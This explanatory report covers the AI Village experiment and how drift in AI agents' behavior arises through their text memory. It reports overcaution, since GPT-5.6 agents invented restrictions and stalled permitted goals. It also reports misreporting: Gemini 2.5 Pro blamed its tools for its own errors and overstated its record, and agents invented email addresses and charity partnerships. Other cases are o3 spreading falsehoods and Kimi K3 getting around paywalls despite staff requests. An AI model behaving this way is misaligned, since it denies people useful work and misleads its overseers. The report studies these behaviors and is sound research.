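# AI Village Experiments as Long-Term Records of Behavioral Drift

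## How an AI village runs and how its agents remember

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from competing companies work alongside each other for months. Each model has its own computer, and they all share a group chat that anyone can read. Sage, a nonprofit, runs the village under the name AI Digest. It opened in April 2025 with four models, which were asked to raise money for charity. By the summer of 2026 it had 27 models, and it was still running that November.

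Most tests of AI systems start from a clean slate and end within hours. In the village, an agent (one language model with its own tools, computer and stored memory) keeps its notes from one task to the next. This makes the village an unusually long record in which to look for drift, meaning a lasting change in an agent's behavior, beliefs or aims that comes from its accumulated experience rather than from a new model, prompt, tool or goal. To look for drift, a researcher first has to know what an agent carries over from one day to the next and what the staff changed in the meantime.

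The staff care about change over time. In *How the AI Village works*, a June 2026 FAQ, Adam Binksmith asks what culture emerges among the agents and whether it shifts over months and across very different goals. In Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, he described the interest more broadly as what models "choose to do in open-ended settings, or their proclivities".

On most Mondays a staff member posts a new goal in the chat. Many goals call for teamwork, some are contests, and sometimes the agents can pick their own. AI Digest keeps a timeline of the village, with summaries written by a Claude model and a warning that they may contain errors. According to this timeline, in 2025 the agents got about 25 people to a park to hear a story they had written, ran competing merchandise stores, and spent a week giving each other therapy. They also designed an experiment on human subjects and found out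 afterwards that they had left out the experimental conditions. Goals can run much longer than a week. The first took 38 days and raised $1,984. On 6 July 2026 each agent got a separate goal to maximize. According to the kickoff message in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), that round would last two to five weeks, but it lasted four months.

### The action loop

Each agent runs in a loop. The village server sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with a tool call to click at a set of coordinates, type text, run a command, or post a message to the chat. The server carries out the call on the agent's Linux computer, takes a screenshot, and sends it to the model in a new prompt. Because the computer has an internet connection and the agent has its own Google and GitHub accounts, its actions reach real websites and people.

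The prompt starts with text the staff wrote about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The agent's memory comes next, as plain text that the agent wrote itself. The prompt ends with recent chat messages, the agent's latest actions, and the reasoning it produced as it took them.

Nothing in this loop trains the model. Binksmith describes the agents as the same models that people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so their weights (the numbers set during training) stay as the companies released them. An agent's experience can affect its later behavior only through text and files. The one exception came in late May 2026, when the agents fine-tuned a separate model, a version of the open model Kimi, to serve as their leader, while their own weights stayed the same. The new model joined the chat as a temporary guest, and staff retired it on 8 June, according to the next kickoff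 message from AI Digest (2026).

The scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory system around a model, is nearly the same for all of them. Gemini models get a few extra reminders to prevent mistakes they kept making, such as guessing where to click. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it uses only text commands. There may be more differences than the June description suggests. In October 2026, according to AI Digest's summary, one agent and a human collaborator found a block of instructions that only Claude models receive, which explained why Claude Haiku 5.5 had refused to post on a certain site.

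Binksmith's team made one check of whether the scaffold holds the agents back. They added a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), and over four months noticed no major difference in competence between the two. This is decent evidence against a large handicap, but it is an impression based on one agent of each kind, and Binksmith mentions no scoring. Staff who were watching for competence could also easily have missed a difference in habits. Binksmith grants that a scaffold built for a single domain would beat the general one there, as game-specific tools do for models playing Pokémon.

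### What an agent carries forward

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of chat and screenshots would overflow it. The agent therefore has to condense its own history, a step called memory consolidation. After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts it to call a "consolidate" tool and write a note of what to keep. The server appends this note to the agent's existing memory and starts a new session, in which the agent has only its memory and recent events. Agents do this so often that the research archive, AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, held about 165,000 memory entries in July 2026. The memory also carries over when the goal changes, which is why Binksmith counts the agents among the longest-running anywhere.

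An agent appends to its memory until it passes a maximum length, then must replace all of it with a shorter version. Staff ask the agent to keep as much as it can, and the scaffold rejects a rewrite that is too short, so that an agent cannot delete most of its memory at once.

The agents worked out that minimum length themselves. On 25 May 2026 Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the village at Sage, gave them a day to improve their memories, and AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to replace about 13,500 characters with about 4,000, but the scaffold rejected the change and returned a message giving the minimum as 7,500. It had accepted an earlier note of 6,486 characters from Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was only appending that note. Tekofsky wrote in her kickoff message that forced rewrites are uncommon. Still, a memory that lasts for months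 may go through several, each one a summary of an earlier summary in the agent's own words. Neither she nor Binksmith mentions any check of the new text against the old.

An agent's rewrite of its memory can go wrong in ways the agent did not choose. AI Digest's village site shows the stored memories of the fine-tuned leader from 29 May 2026. In one entry, the agent plans fifteen sections, from its identity to its next steps, and lists facts it must not lose. It then writes several pages and breaks off in the ninth section, partway through a list of software functions. The planned sections on the timeline, operational lessons and next steps are missing, presumably because the output hit a length limit. In its planning notes, the agent remarks that its previous memory had also ended mid-sentence. This was a temporary agent with an unusual setup, so other agents may not have the same problem.

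That entry did keep a rule, written in capitals, never to open the village's own website. By the agent's account, it had opened the site that morning, seen a live picture of its own screen, taken it for the screen of a colleague stuck in a loop, and kept clicking to help. Agents in the village remember experiences by reducing them to instructions like this one, which later sessions load.

An agent may still not follow an instruction in its memory. During the memory day, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent duplicate feedback even though its memory contained a rule against doing so. It concluded that "Rules in memory don't run themselves" and proposed turning each rule into a step at a fixed point in the work. GPT-5.5 went further and wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages.

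Agents can also store their experience in files. Several agents moved most of their notes to GitHub that day and planned to keep only a short pointer in memory. Claude Opus 4.5 supposedly cut its memory from 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18,000 to 823. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the scaffold, since ordinary consolidation only adds text and 7,500 characters is well over 1,000 words. Perhaps the agents were measuring a draft, or the Claude model that wrote the summary got it wrong. A file helps only if the agent opens it. In her August 2026 essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, found that agents write exhaustive records and then fail to return to them.

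Agents can also use a search tool to ask a question about a range of dates. A second AI then reads the full chat transcript for that period and writes an answer. As Binksmith describes it, the tool covers chat, so its answers depend on what agents said at the time. An agent also has to notice a gap in its memory before it will search.

Kozobarich distinguishes two ways this system fails. The first is simple forgetting. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. In the second, which is harder to catch, the agent saves a conclusion but drops the doubts and reasoning behind it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Within a session an agent can check its action log, but a few summaries later it has only a line such as "I verified this", which it treats as settled in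 every new session. The second failure matters more for drift because it could let a mistaken belief last for months without any change to the model.

### How the setup has changed

Sources disagree on the start date. Binksmith gives 1 April 2025, but the dataset page and the timeline give 2 April, and staff marked the anniversary on 2 April in AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). Day numbers count calendar days from 2 April. The village is idle on most weekends, so it had run on fewer than 419 days by "Day 419" (25 May 2026).

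The daily hours are harder to establish. Binksmith's answers from June 2026 give four hours a day. A late July copy of those answers in the project's newsletter, AI Village, gives eight hours near the top but still has the old figures of four hours a day and 20 a week further down. Eight is correct for that date, since the kickoff message of 6 July also gives eight. That schedule seems to have continued through the autumn, as AI Digest logged 742 hours over the 90 weekdays from 6 July to 6 November, a little more than eight a day.

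Headcounts between late 2025 and mid-2026 come from weaker sources. A post by a village agent on Mark Carrigan's blog (2026) lists 13 agents in February, while Hindustan Times reported 11 in March. A kickoff message of 16 March, in AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026), shows the chat split into two rooms, #best and #rest. The most capable model from each leading company was in #best, later joined by the best open model, and the other agents were in #rest.

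| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 April 2025 | Start with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; two hours a day; viewers can write in the chat | Hindustan Times, Kozobarich, Binksmith |
| 15 April to 23 May 2025 | Five models leave and five join, so the number stays at four | AI Digest |
| 18 July 2025 | Three hours a day | AI Digest |
| 18 August 2025 | Three models join, which makes seven | AI Digest |
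| August 2025 | Staff close the chat to viewers | Binksmith |
| 22 October 2025 | Four hours a day | AI Digest |
| February 2026 | About 13 agents | Mark Carrigan's blog |
| 16 March 2026 | Staff split the agents into #best and #rest | AI Digest |
| By 25 May 2026 | Automated nudges to idle agents | AI Digest |
| By 16 June 2026 | More than 15 agents; they need staff approval to contact people | Binksmith |
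| 6 July 2026 | 22 agents, all in one room (#general); eight hours a day; a separate goal in each agent's prompt | AI Digest |
| August 2026 | 27 agents | Kozobarich |
| Mid-August 2026 | Staff switch off the nudges | AI Digest |
| Mid-to-late October 2026 | Staff remove the tool with which agents could pause | AI Digest |

AI Digest's account mentions at least eleven models that joined between 1 September and early November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but gives no new total. Binksmith says that agents rarely leave, which fits the later period better than the first weeks. By 24 April 2025, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained of the original four. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived that day and was still at work in November 2026, so a later section covers it separately.

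Some of these changes could be mistaken for drift. In December 2025 the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation, and AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records complaints from Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, two well-known programmers. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how valuable their messages were to recipients, or didn't consider it at all. Staff therefore introduced a tool that agents must use to submit the recipient and content of any outreach, which staff approve only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to outside AIs are exempt. If an agent writes to fewer strangers after that, the tool alone may explain the change.

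### Staff intervention, and why this is a field site

When viewers could still write in the chat, they helped agents that were stuck, sent agents on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Binksmith thinks the early models needed the help. Since August 2025 the people in the chat have mostly been staff, whose policy is to avoid intervening. In June 2026 he estimated that they usually send one kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. Staff step in when the scaffold breaks, when agents are understandably confused about it, and sometimes when agents have wandered far from the goal. At other times they let the agents continue to see what happens.

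Even a mild steering message can redirect a week's work. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), a staff member gently reminded the agents in December 2025 that most of the computer bugs they were documenting were their own errors, and they switched to building tools. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that in June 2026, agents in #rest ran millions of arithmetic loops to raise a score for impressiveness until Binksmith intervened.

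No one has published an updated intervention rate for the longer days since July 2026, and some interventions in that period had large effects. In late July, someone named george, apparently an admin, moved Claude Opus 5 from word puzzles to mathematics. By November, the agent claimed to have disproved about 480 conjectures. A reader who saw only the output might think the agent had gradually developed an interest in mathematics on its own. Other interventions had no visible effect. In November, a staff member repeatedly asked Kimi K3 to stop getting around paywalls, and no reply appears.

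Kozobarich writes that the village is not a controlled experiment and calls it "closer to a field site". AI Digest does not use her term, but it runs the village that way. Staff add nearly every new frontier model, change the goal most weeks, improve the scaffold as they go and give the agents access to the live internet. Binksmith defends this breadth by saying the aim is to see capabilities, inclinations and social behavior in as many real settings as possible. But it also means nobody can rerun a week with one thing changed, so the dataset page tells researchers to read a dated log of scaffold changes before drawing any conclusion about behavior over time.

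The staff came closest to a repeat on the first anniversary, when they set the original charity goal again and limited it to four agents to make the two attempts easier to compare. By then the models were different, the agents' day was twice as long, and viewers could no longer write in the chat. Sage prefers to test particular hypotheses in a separate copy of the village. MATS's *AI Village*, a call for research fellows, offers those in Tekofsky's stream the chance to run their own experimental version.

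## What counts as drift when models, tools and goals also change

Anyone who notices a change in the village's logs has to work out its cause afterwards. Drift, a lasting change that comes from one agent's own experience, is only one possible explanation. An agent carries that experience forward only as text, so a simple test for drift is whether the same model, with the same prompt, tools and goal, would act differently with a different memory.

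*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a laboratory version of this test. Each model did the same task with no memory, with a neutral memory and with a biased one, and the researchers checked whether its tool calls got worse. Biased memories made them much worse in every model, while neutral ones did little harm. The neutral memory controls for the possibility that any extra text in a prompt might change what a model does. The village has no such control. Tekofsky admits in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that it has only one instance of each model, with one memory state, so she can't distinguish what is inherent to the model from what depends on that memory.

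It is reasonable to call a change in behavior lasting if it survives memory consolidation. An agent that has just read an angry email may be more careful for the rest of the session, but that is only a reaction. The change has lasted if the agent is still more careful once the email has left its context and only its own notes remain.

An agent that learns from its mistakes has drifted, in this sense, as much as one that picks up a bad habit. The word "drift" sounds negative, but using it for both kinds of change lets a researcher look for the cause of a change before deciding whether it is bad.

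### Five other sources of change

Roster change is probably the easiest to mistake for drift, because the group's average behavior moves when models join or leave, even if no individual agent has changed. A scaffold change, such as a new tool or an edit to the prompt, can shift every agent's behavior at once. A new assigned goal also shifts behavior, since agents working on poverty have more reason to email charities than agents playing chess. The goal stays in the prompt, so it keeps influencing an agent long after the kickoff message.

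Outside influence is harder to separate from drift, because whatever a person says to an agent is also part of the agent's experience. Village agents browse the internet and receive email, which is why Binksmith says only that their strategies are "probably" their own invention. One way to separate them is to check whether the agent can still see the message that influenced it. If it can, and does what the message asks, that is outside influence. If it does the same thing months later because of a note in its memory, that is drift, even though a person started it.

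Text from other agents can have a similar effect. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one day in the village, describes a Day 238 post in which Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to be new to the village. It wasn't new, and seems to have copied an introduction by Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude models are apparently bad at telling each other apart, so an agent may continue to treat another agent's history as its own.

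The fifth source is an update by the model's provider. Providers host most of these models on their own servers and could change how a model behaves without changing its name. AI Digest stores each agent's model name and logs its own changes to the scaffold, but neither record would show a silent update. Asking the model the same questions every week, with an empty memory, could detect one. It would also be a clue if two agents with the same model but separate memories changed on the same day, though the village has rarely had such a pair.

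### Goals, beliefs and values

In an invented example, an agent with the goal of selling T-shirts stops listing them. If it has come to believe that the shop's website is broken, that is belief drift, and showing it a working page should get it selling again. If it knows the site works but has come to see advertising as a kind of spam, that is value drift. Showing it a working page won't help, and the same objection to advertising should reappear under its next goal.

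Both cases also involve goal drift, the distance between what the agent was supposed to do and what it does, whatever the reason. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated stock market by comparing what an agent bought under pressure with what it bought in a baseline run without pressure. If 80% of its budget went to stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They measured trades because a model's account of its own motives may be wrong. The village records each assigned goal but has no baseline run.

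An agent can stop following its instructions because it still holds the values it had before. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke constraints in their system prompts more and more often when the pressure to do so appealed to a value such as security. They probably learned to favor that value in training, and the pressure led them to act on it.

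An agent's beliefs can also drift without changing its behavior. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was using part of its memory to store a long list of discussion threads it had to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". She traced the list to a harmless note. The agent had noticed that agents on outside social media were talking to themselves in circles, and had marked the threads to avoid joining in. During memory consolidation, it rewrote the reason as a threat to its sanity. It kept avoiding the threads, so a log of its actions might show nothing unusual. To find the change, a researcher would have to compare its memory before and after consolidation.

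The literature uses these terms less precisely. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says or does once text has accumulated in its context. Its "beliefs" include moral stances, which this report would count as values. GPT-5 shifted on 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and on 40.6% when measured by its actions. In the paper's persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed early, while behavior changed more as the conversation got longer. Statements are therefore a poor substitute for actions in dating a change in an agent. The tests also did not involve memory consolidation, so they don't show whether the shifts would survive it.

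Calling any of this drift also requires knowing how the agent behaved at the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,200 simulated people value profiles from a world survey, had them hold repeated discussions, and stored a summary of each discussion in memory. About half failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, and only 2 to 7% drifted after that. Someone who had looked only at the last conversation would have mistaken many of the initial failures for drift.

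### Why value drift through memory worries people

Once a model runs as an agent with long-term memory, its notes affect what it does, and they may contain things that no pre-release tester saw. Geng and colleagues worry that the resulting change could go unnoticed, since text builds up in the context without the user doing anything, and that it could move the model away from its original alignment (the values and limits its developer trained into it).

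*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way this could happen. As repeated summaries move a memory away from what happened, biases can build up in it and pull the agent away from its instructions. Arike and colleagues are concerned about intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent goal. Memory consolidation seems well suited to producing this, since a summary could shorten "get more followers so that people donate" to "get more followers" and drop the reason for wanting them.

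There are reasons not to be too alarmed yet. The best agent that Arike and colleagues tested, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in their hardest setting. Atif and colleagues found little drift after excluding the agents that started out wrong. But these runs were short compared with a village agent's history. People can also read and correct memory stored in plain text, which they can't do with a model's weights, though this is a safeguard only if someone reads the memory.

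### Separating the agents from the average

Many questions about the village concern the whole group, such as whether agents make fewer false claims than they used to. The group's rate is each agent's rate weighted by its share of the activity. When it changes, a researcher can split the change exactly into two parts:

change in group rate = sum over agents of (average share × change in rate) + sum over agents of (average rate × change in share)

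"Average" means the midpoint between the earlier and later values. The first sum measures change within agents, and the second measures change in the group's makeup. In the invented example below, agent A accounts for all the activity at first and makes false claims 10% of the time. Later, A accounts for half the activity and makes false claims 14% of the time, while a newcomer, B, accounts for the other half and makes them 2% of the time.

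| Invented example | Share of activity | False-claim rate | Within agents | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% → 50% | 10% → 14% | 0.75 × 4 = +3 | 12 × −0.5 = −6 |
| Agent B | 0% → 50% | 2% → 2% | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.5 = +1 |
| Group | | 10% → 8% | +3 points | −5 points |

The group looks better by two points, although its only long-standing member got worse. The calculation assumes that B's rate would also have been 2% in the earlier period, when B wasn't there. If it would have been 6%, the parts become +2 and −4, with the same total. Nobody can determine that rate from the logs, so it is safer to look at agents that were present throughout.

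The first sum also includes changes that aren't drift, because a new tool or goal can change what the same agent does. Drift can also affect the second sum. If an agent's experience makes it go quiet, its share of the messages falls and the average moves, even though no agent has joined or left. This matters in the village because the shares are so unequal. In November 2026, AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a profile of one agent that also compares it with the others, listed DeepSeek-V3.2 at 21.3 chat messages an hour and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.2. An average over all messages would reflect DeepSeek's behavior far more than Opus's.

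AI Digest's best-known finding about change over time almost entirely reflects a change in the roster. Reviewing 2025, Tekofsky reports that models from early in the year made up contact lists, abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets and gave up in despair, while those from the end of the year stayed on task. She compares o3 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5. These are different agents, and she presents the change as progress between models.

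Some comparisons between agents are better controlled than others. Opus 4.5 played 15 games in the chess tournament to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's 8. The two had the same goal at the same time, so neither the goal nor a later scaffold change explains the gap. But their memories differed, because Sonnet had been in the village since April and Opus was new. A fresh Sonnet might have done better or worse. Village averages can also change when an agent leaves. Staff removed o3 after it had spread false information for months, which would have made the village more truthful on average even if every remaining agent had stayed the same.

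### The same fundraiser, a year apart

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* covers the first attempt at the charity goal. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) covers the second in a summary by a Claude model. The 2025 donor counts come from the agents' own campaign post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, and the name of the 2026 charity comes from a forum post by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

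| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 ($1,481 for Helen Keller International, $503 for Malaria Consortium) | $510 for Doctors Without Borders |
| Donors | 17 and 9 | 17 |
| Length | 38 days on the timeline, 30 in the recap; about 60 hours | 23 days; apparently 93 hours |
| Agents at the start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
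| Changes during the run | o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace three of the four | Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 join near the end |
| Memory at the start | None from earlier goals | Notes from earlier goals |
| Viewers | Could write in the chat | Could not write in the chat |
| Writing to strangers | No approval tool | Not allowed unsolicited; approval tool from 14 April |
| Sum to beat | None | $232 by mistake, then $1,984 |
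| Choice of charity | Agents weighed cost-effectiveness | Staff recommended a well-known one |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Many people already used agents at work |

No agent took part in both attempts, so the drop from $1,984 to $510 can't be drift. It doesn't show that the newer models are worse at fundraising either. Tekofsky thinks the audience is the main reason. Viewers gave most of the money raised in 2025, but in 2026 they were less excited and couldn't join in through the chat. She considers the later agents' work more impressive, with several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

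Some drift may have occurred within the 2026 attempt. The agents had just spent a week interacting with AI agents outside the village, and they then aimed most of their promotion at AIs, which were unlikely to donate. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky reads this focus on AIs as a carryover from the week before. If she is right, it fits the definition, because the goal had changed and the habit remained. But the rules also encouraged this focus, since staff restricted unsolicited contact with people but not contact with outside AIs. The habit also changed fairly easily. After Tekofsky urged the agents on day 379 to do more than post links, they turned to games, videos and a live question page for human donors.

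The sum to beat is a harder case. Until Binksmith corrected them on day 378, the agents believed that the first fundraiser had made $232, a figure they had found on a page by one of the Sonnets, and they celebrated beating it. Several agents shared this false belief for up to twelve days, and it may well have passed through a few memory consolidations. It still isn't drift on the available evidence, because nothing suggests that the agents ever had the right number. They seem to have started out wrong, like half of the simulated people in the study by Atif and colleagues.

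### Contact with people

The way agents deal with people outside the village has changed several times since 2025. In the first months, they seldom contacted strangers unless a goal called for it, and they did it badly. According to AI Digest, several agents kept typing email subject lines into the recipient field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you note to a donor and made up the address.

Tekofsky reports that in autumn 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while pursuing goals on poverty and game development. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Most of the emails contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities. More capable models had joined by then, and both goals gave agents a reason to write to people. The new models and goals are enough to explain the difference from spring. Evidence of drift would have to come from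 an agent present since spring, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sending more emails than it did then under similar goals.

Staff then changed the scaffold. After the December complaints, they told agents in their prompts not to send unsolicited messages, and in April 2026 they added the approval tool. The prompt alone didn't stop every agent. During the second fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro pitched its story to journalists until a staff member reminded it of the rule, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

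In summer 2026 some agents restricted themselves well beyond what staff had asked. GPT-5.6 Luna joined on 9 July with the goal of building relationships with agents outside the village. According to its profile, which a Claude model wrote, Luna started productively, trading favors with colleagues and then, with staff approval, posting one public message to each of six outside projects. Nobody replied, and Luna never followed up. It then waited for weeks, willing to act only on a fresh invitation that addressed it by name and defined a task and stopping point. When the scaffold's automated reminders marked it as idle, Luna answered that it was "enforcing the consent boundary for my assigned goal".

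This case resembles drift more than any other in the history of contact. The agent and its goal stayed the same for four months. It approached outsiders early on but later stopped, after an experience that could plausibly have discouraged it. Its rule was also stricter than the staff's, which let agents contact outside AIs without approval.

But two other GPT-5.6 agents behaved much as Luna did. GPT-5.6 Terra joined on the same day with the goal of maximizing views on YouTube, and posted its first short video that day. It then decided that further uploads would be "performative" without better analytics, and had posted three by November, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*. GPT-5.6 Sol's goal was to make as much play money as possible on Manifold, a prediction market. For weeks it ran so many self-imposed checks on each trade that it hardly traded, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.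 The three agents had separate memories and unrelated goals, and only Luna had written to six projects and heard nothing back. When agents with different experiences develop the same habit, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their training or the village's rules on outreach.

The habit isn't limited to GPT-5.6. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* (2026) reports that by November, that older agent was stopping at every ambiguity. The habit could be a trait of OpenAI's models, or the agents may have picked it up from one another.

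Training and memory may well work together here. A model that tends to be cautious writes a cautious rule, reads it at the start of the next session, and adds another. In that case, the tendency comes from training, and the increasing strictness of the rules is drift. One could test this by giving a fresh GPT-5.6 Luna the same goal and scaffold with an empty memory, and seeing whether it contacts outsiders, as the original did in July, or waits, as the original did in October.

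If it is drift, the agents' responses to criticism suggest what kind. After another agent passed on a human collaborator's complaint, Sol conceded that its "self-authored controls" had become "goal-defeating paralysis" and were not the same as the platform's rules. It made about sixteen trades that day and kept trading actively until the goal ended. Its earlier restraint looks like a habit based partly on a mistaken belief about what was required. Luna and Terra also conceded, when Binksmith asked them, that they had been waiting too much, but they kept waiting. They seem to have valued restraint for its own sake, which is closer to value drift, or to a value they had from the start.

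The logs from mid-November 2026 aren't enough to tell whether Luna's behavior had drifted. Luna's memory from that time still describes it as waiting for an assignment, but by then the village had a new goal, a census of the world's AI agents, and the two agents in charge had ordered the agents in Luna's room to take no action.

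## Changes within one agent: Gemini 2.5 Pro over more than a year

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much longer record than GPT-5.6 Luna. It joined the village on 24 April 2025 and by late November 2026 had worked there for 419 days and taken 358,414 computer actions, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that a Claude model wrote. For much of that time it blamed its computer for failures that were mostly its own mistakes. Staff or other agents told it so three times, and it agreed each time. Since the model stayed the same throughout, one can look at what each correction changed and what came back afterwards.

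### From a broken computer to a hostile one

The profile describes even Gemini's first tasks as sagas about uncooperative tools. When something blocked it, Gemini would post hundreds of near-identical "I will wait" messages.

Gemini's first crisis came in summer 2025, when the agents competed to sell merchandise. Gemini had to open an online store and list a T-shirt. It reported that a "Publish" button did not work, that a paint program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that it had lost access to its own files. On 9 July it published a plea for help on Telegraph, a free publishing site. In the plea, which Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Gemini calls itself "completely isolated" and blames "a fundamentally broken environment".

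Gemini was not isolated, since it had already emailed the staff helpdesk and ignored the reply, as staff note in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini's own account of the contest with their corrections. Two people stepped in the next day. One of them, Zak, found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it had been misusing the tool that gives a button's screen coordinates. After a full restart, Gemini could work again. Staff acknowledge one real fault, in the part of the scaffold that ran its terminal.

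Gemini wrote its account afterward and included Zak's diagnosis, but kept its old explanation as well. It described the two weeks as a cascade of system failures, blamed a Firefox feature that staff say was not at fault, and proposed donating its $22 profit to a browser stability project. It also said it had raced to list the shirt with a day left, when the shirt had gone up with five days to spare.

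By late autumn, Gemini was naming its problems. The agents began writing Substack newsletters on 17 November, and Gemini posted 17 times, according to *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), a set of notes by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz. Two of the posts were titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". The notes also describe a week in which Gemini led the other agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. In December, it and Gemini 3 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "The Dock Trap". Gemini had called its environment broken in July, but now it also wrote of "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers", as if something were working against it.

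On 9 December Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behavior from their computers nearly always came from a wrong input, and that the two Geminis were especially prone to misreading their mistakes. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the failures were "likely my own user errors" and that documenting them was a waste of time. In its memory, it recorded the message as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation", an event that had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". The entry correctly attributed the bugs to the agent's own errors, but it was as grandiose as the catalogue it replaced.

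Gemini did change its approach for the rest of that week. It spent two and a half days trying to get a single file through email, shared links and command-line downloads, until Gemini 3 Pro pasted the file into the chat in 24 pieces. That was a poor use of the time, but Gemini was at least trying to finish a task.

This had ended by mid-February 2026 at the latest, when Gemini wrote to the helpdesk about "game-breaking bugs" during a chess tournament. Staff answered that it was the last day and that Gemini should do its best with workarounds. Gemini was now aggrieved at the staff as well as the bugs, and called their answer "deeply disappointing". It quit and appointed itself historian of the event, which Time (2026) reports it was soon calling a "slow-motion train wreck".

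By June, Gemini claimed in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto" to have "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary operating through the system, and it built a simulation so that others could experience this. In the third week of June, while other agents played text adventures, it recorded 58 "systemic hostile attacks" and, by the official count, never played its assigned game. It was trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto despite what it called a "Total System Lockdown". It had also been repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken" for weeks.

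### The intervention of 22 June 2026

That Monday, Tekofsky gave the other agents the new goal of helping Gemini. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) includes her message. She let them operate Gemini's computer through a browser and told them to "remain true to what you think is logical and real", which ruled out humoring Gemini.

When fifteen agents gathered in one room, Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed them as reinforcements against a "network blockade". It had just searched for firewall software and, although the results were ordinary, announced that it had got past the adversary's filter.

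The helpers tried many approaches at once. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that it was imagining the adversary, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the language of therapy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without asking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 urged Gemini 2.5 Pro to leave its firewall alone. Then Opus 4.8 noticed that the group was ganging up on Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked the others to wait.

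In ordinary tests, a command that fetches a web page worked, and so did a simulated software installation. GPT-5.4, which had access to Gemini's machine, found that the Hyphanet download page loaded normally. The blocked connections that had alarmed Gemini were routine firewall behavior. Gemini wrote that the tests had disproved its blockade hypothesis and that it was "formally retracting" its claim of a hostile adversary.

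Gemini gave up a belief it had held for weeks by the end of one afternoon, but accounts differ on how long this took. In AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), Tekofsky writes that the whole recovery took nine minutes, while AI Digest's model-written summary puts the kickoff message at 16:00 and the agents' verdict at 17:04. Tekofsky may have started counting later, or she may mean the moment Gemini first gave way rather than the formal retraction.

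Tekofsky then checked whether the correction lasted. The full correction was still in Gemini's memory that evening and a week later. Gemini accepted assigned goals again and seemed to be in a better mood, but it was no better at carrying them out. Tekofsky wrote, "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug," after Gemini went straight back to struggling with the interface.

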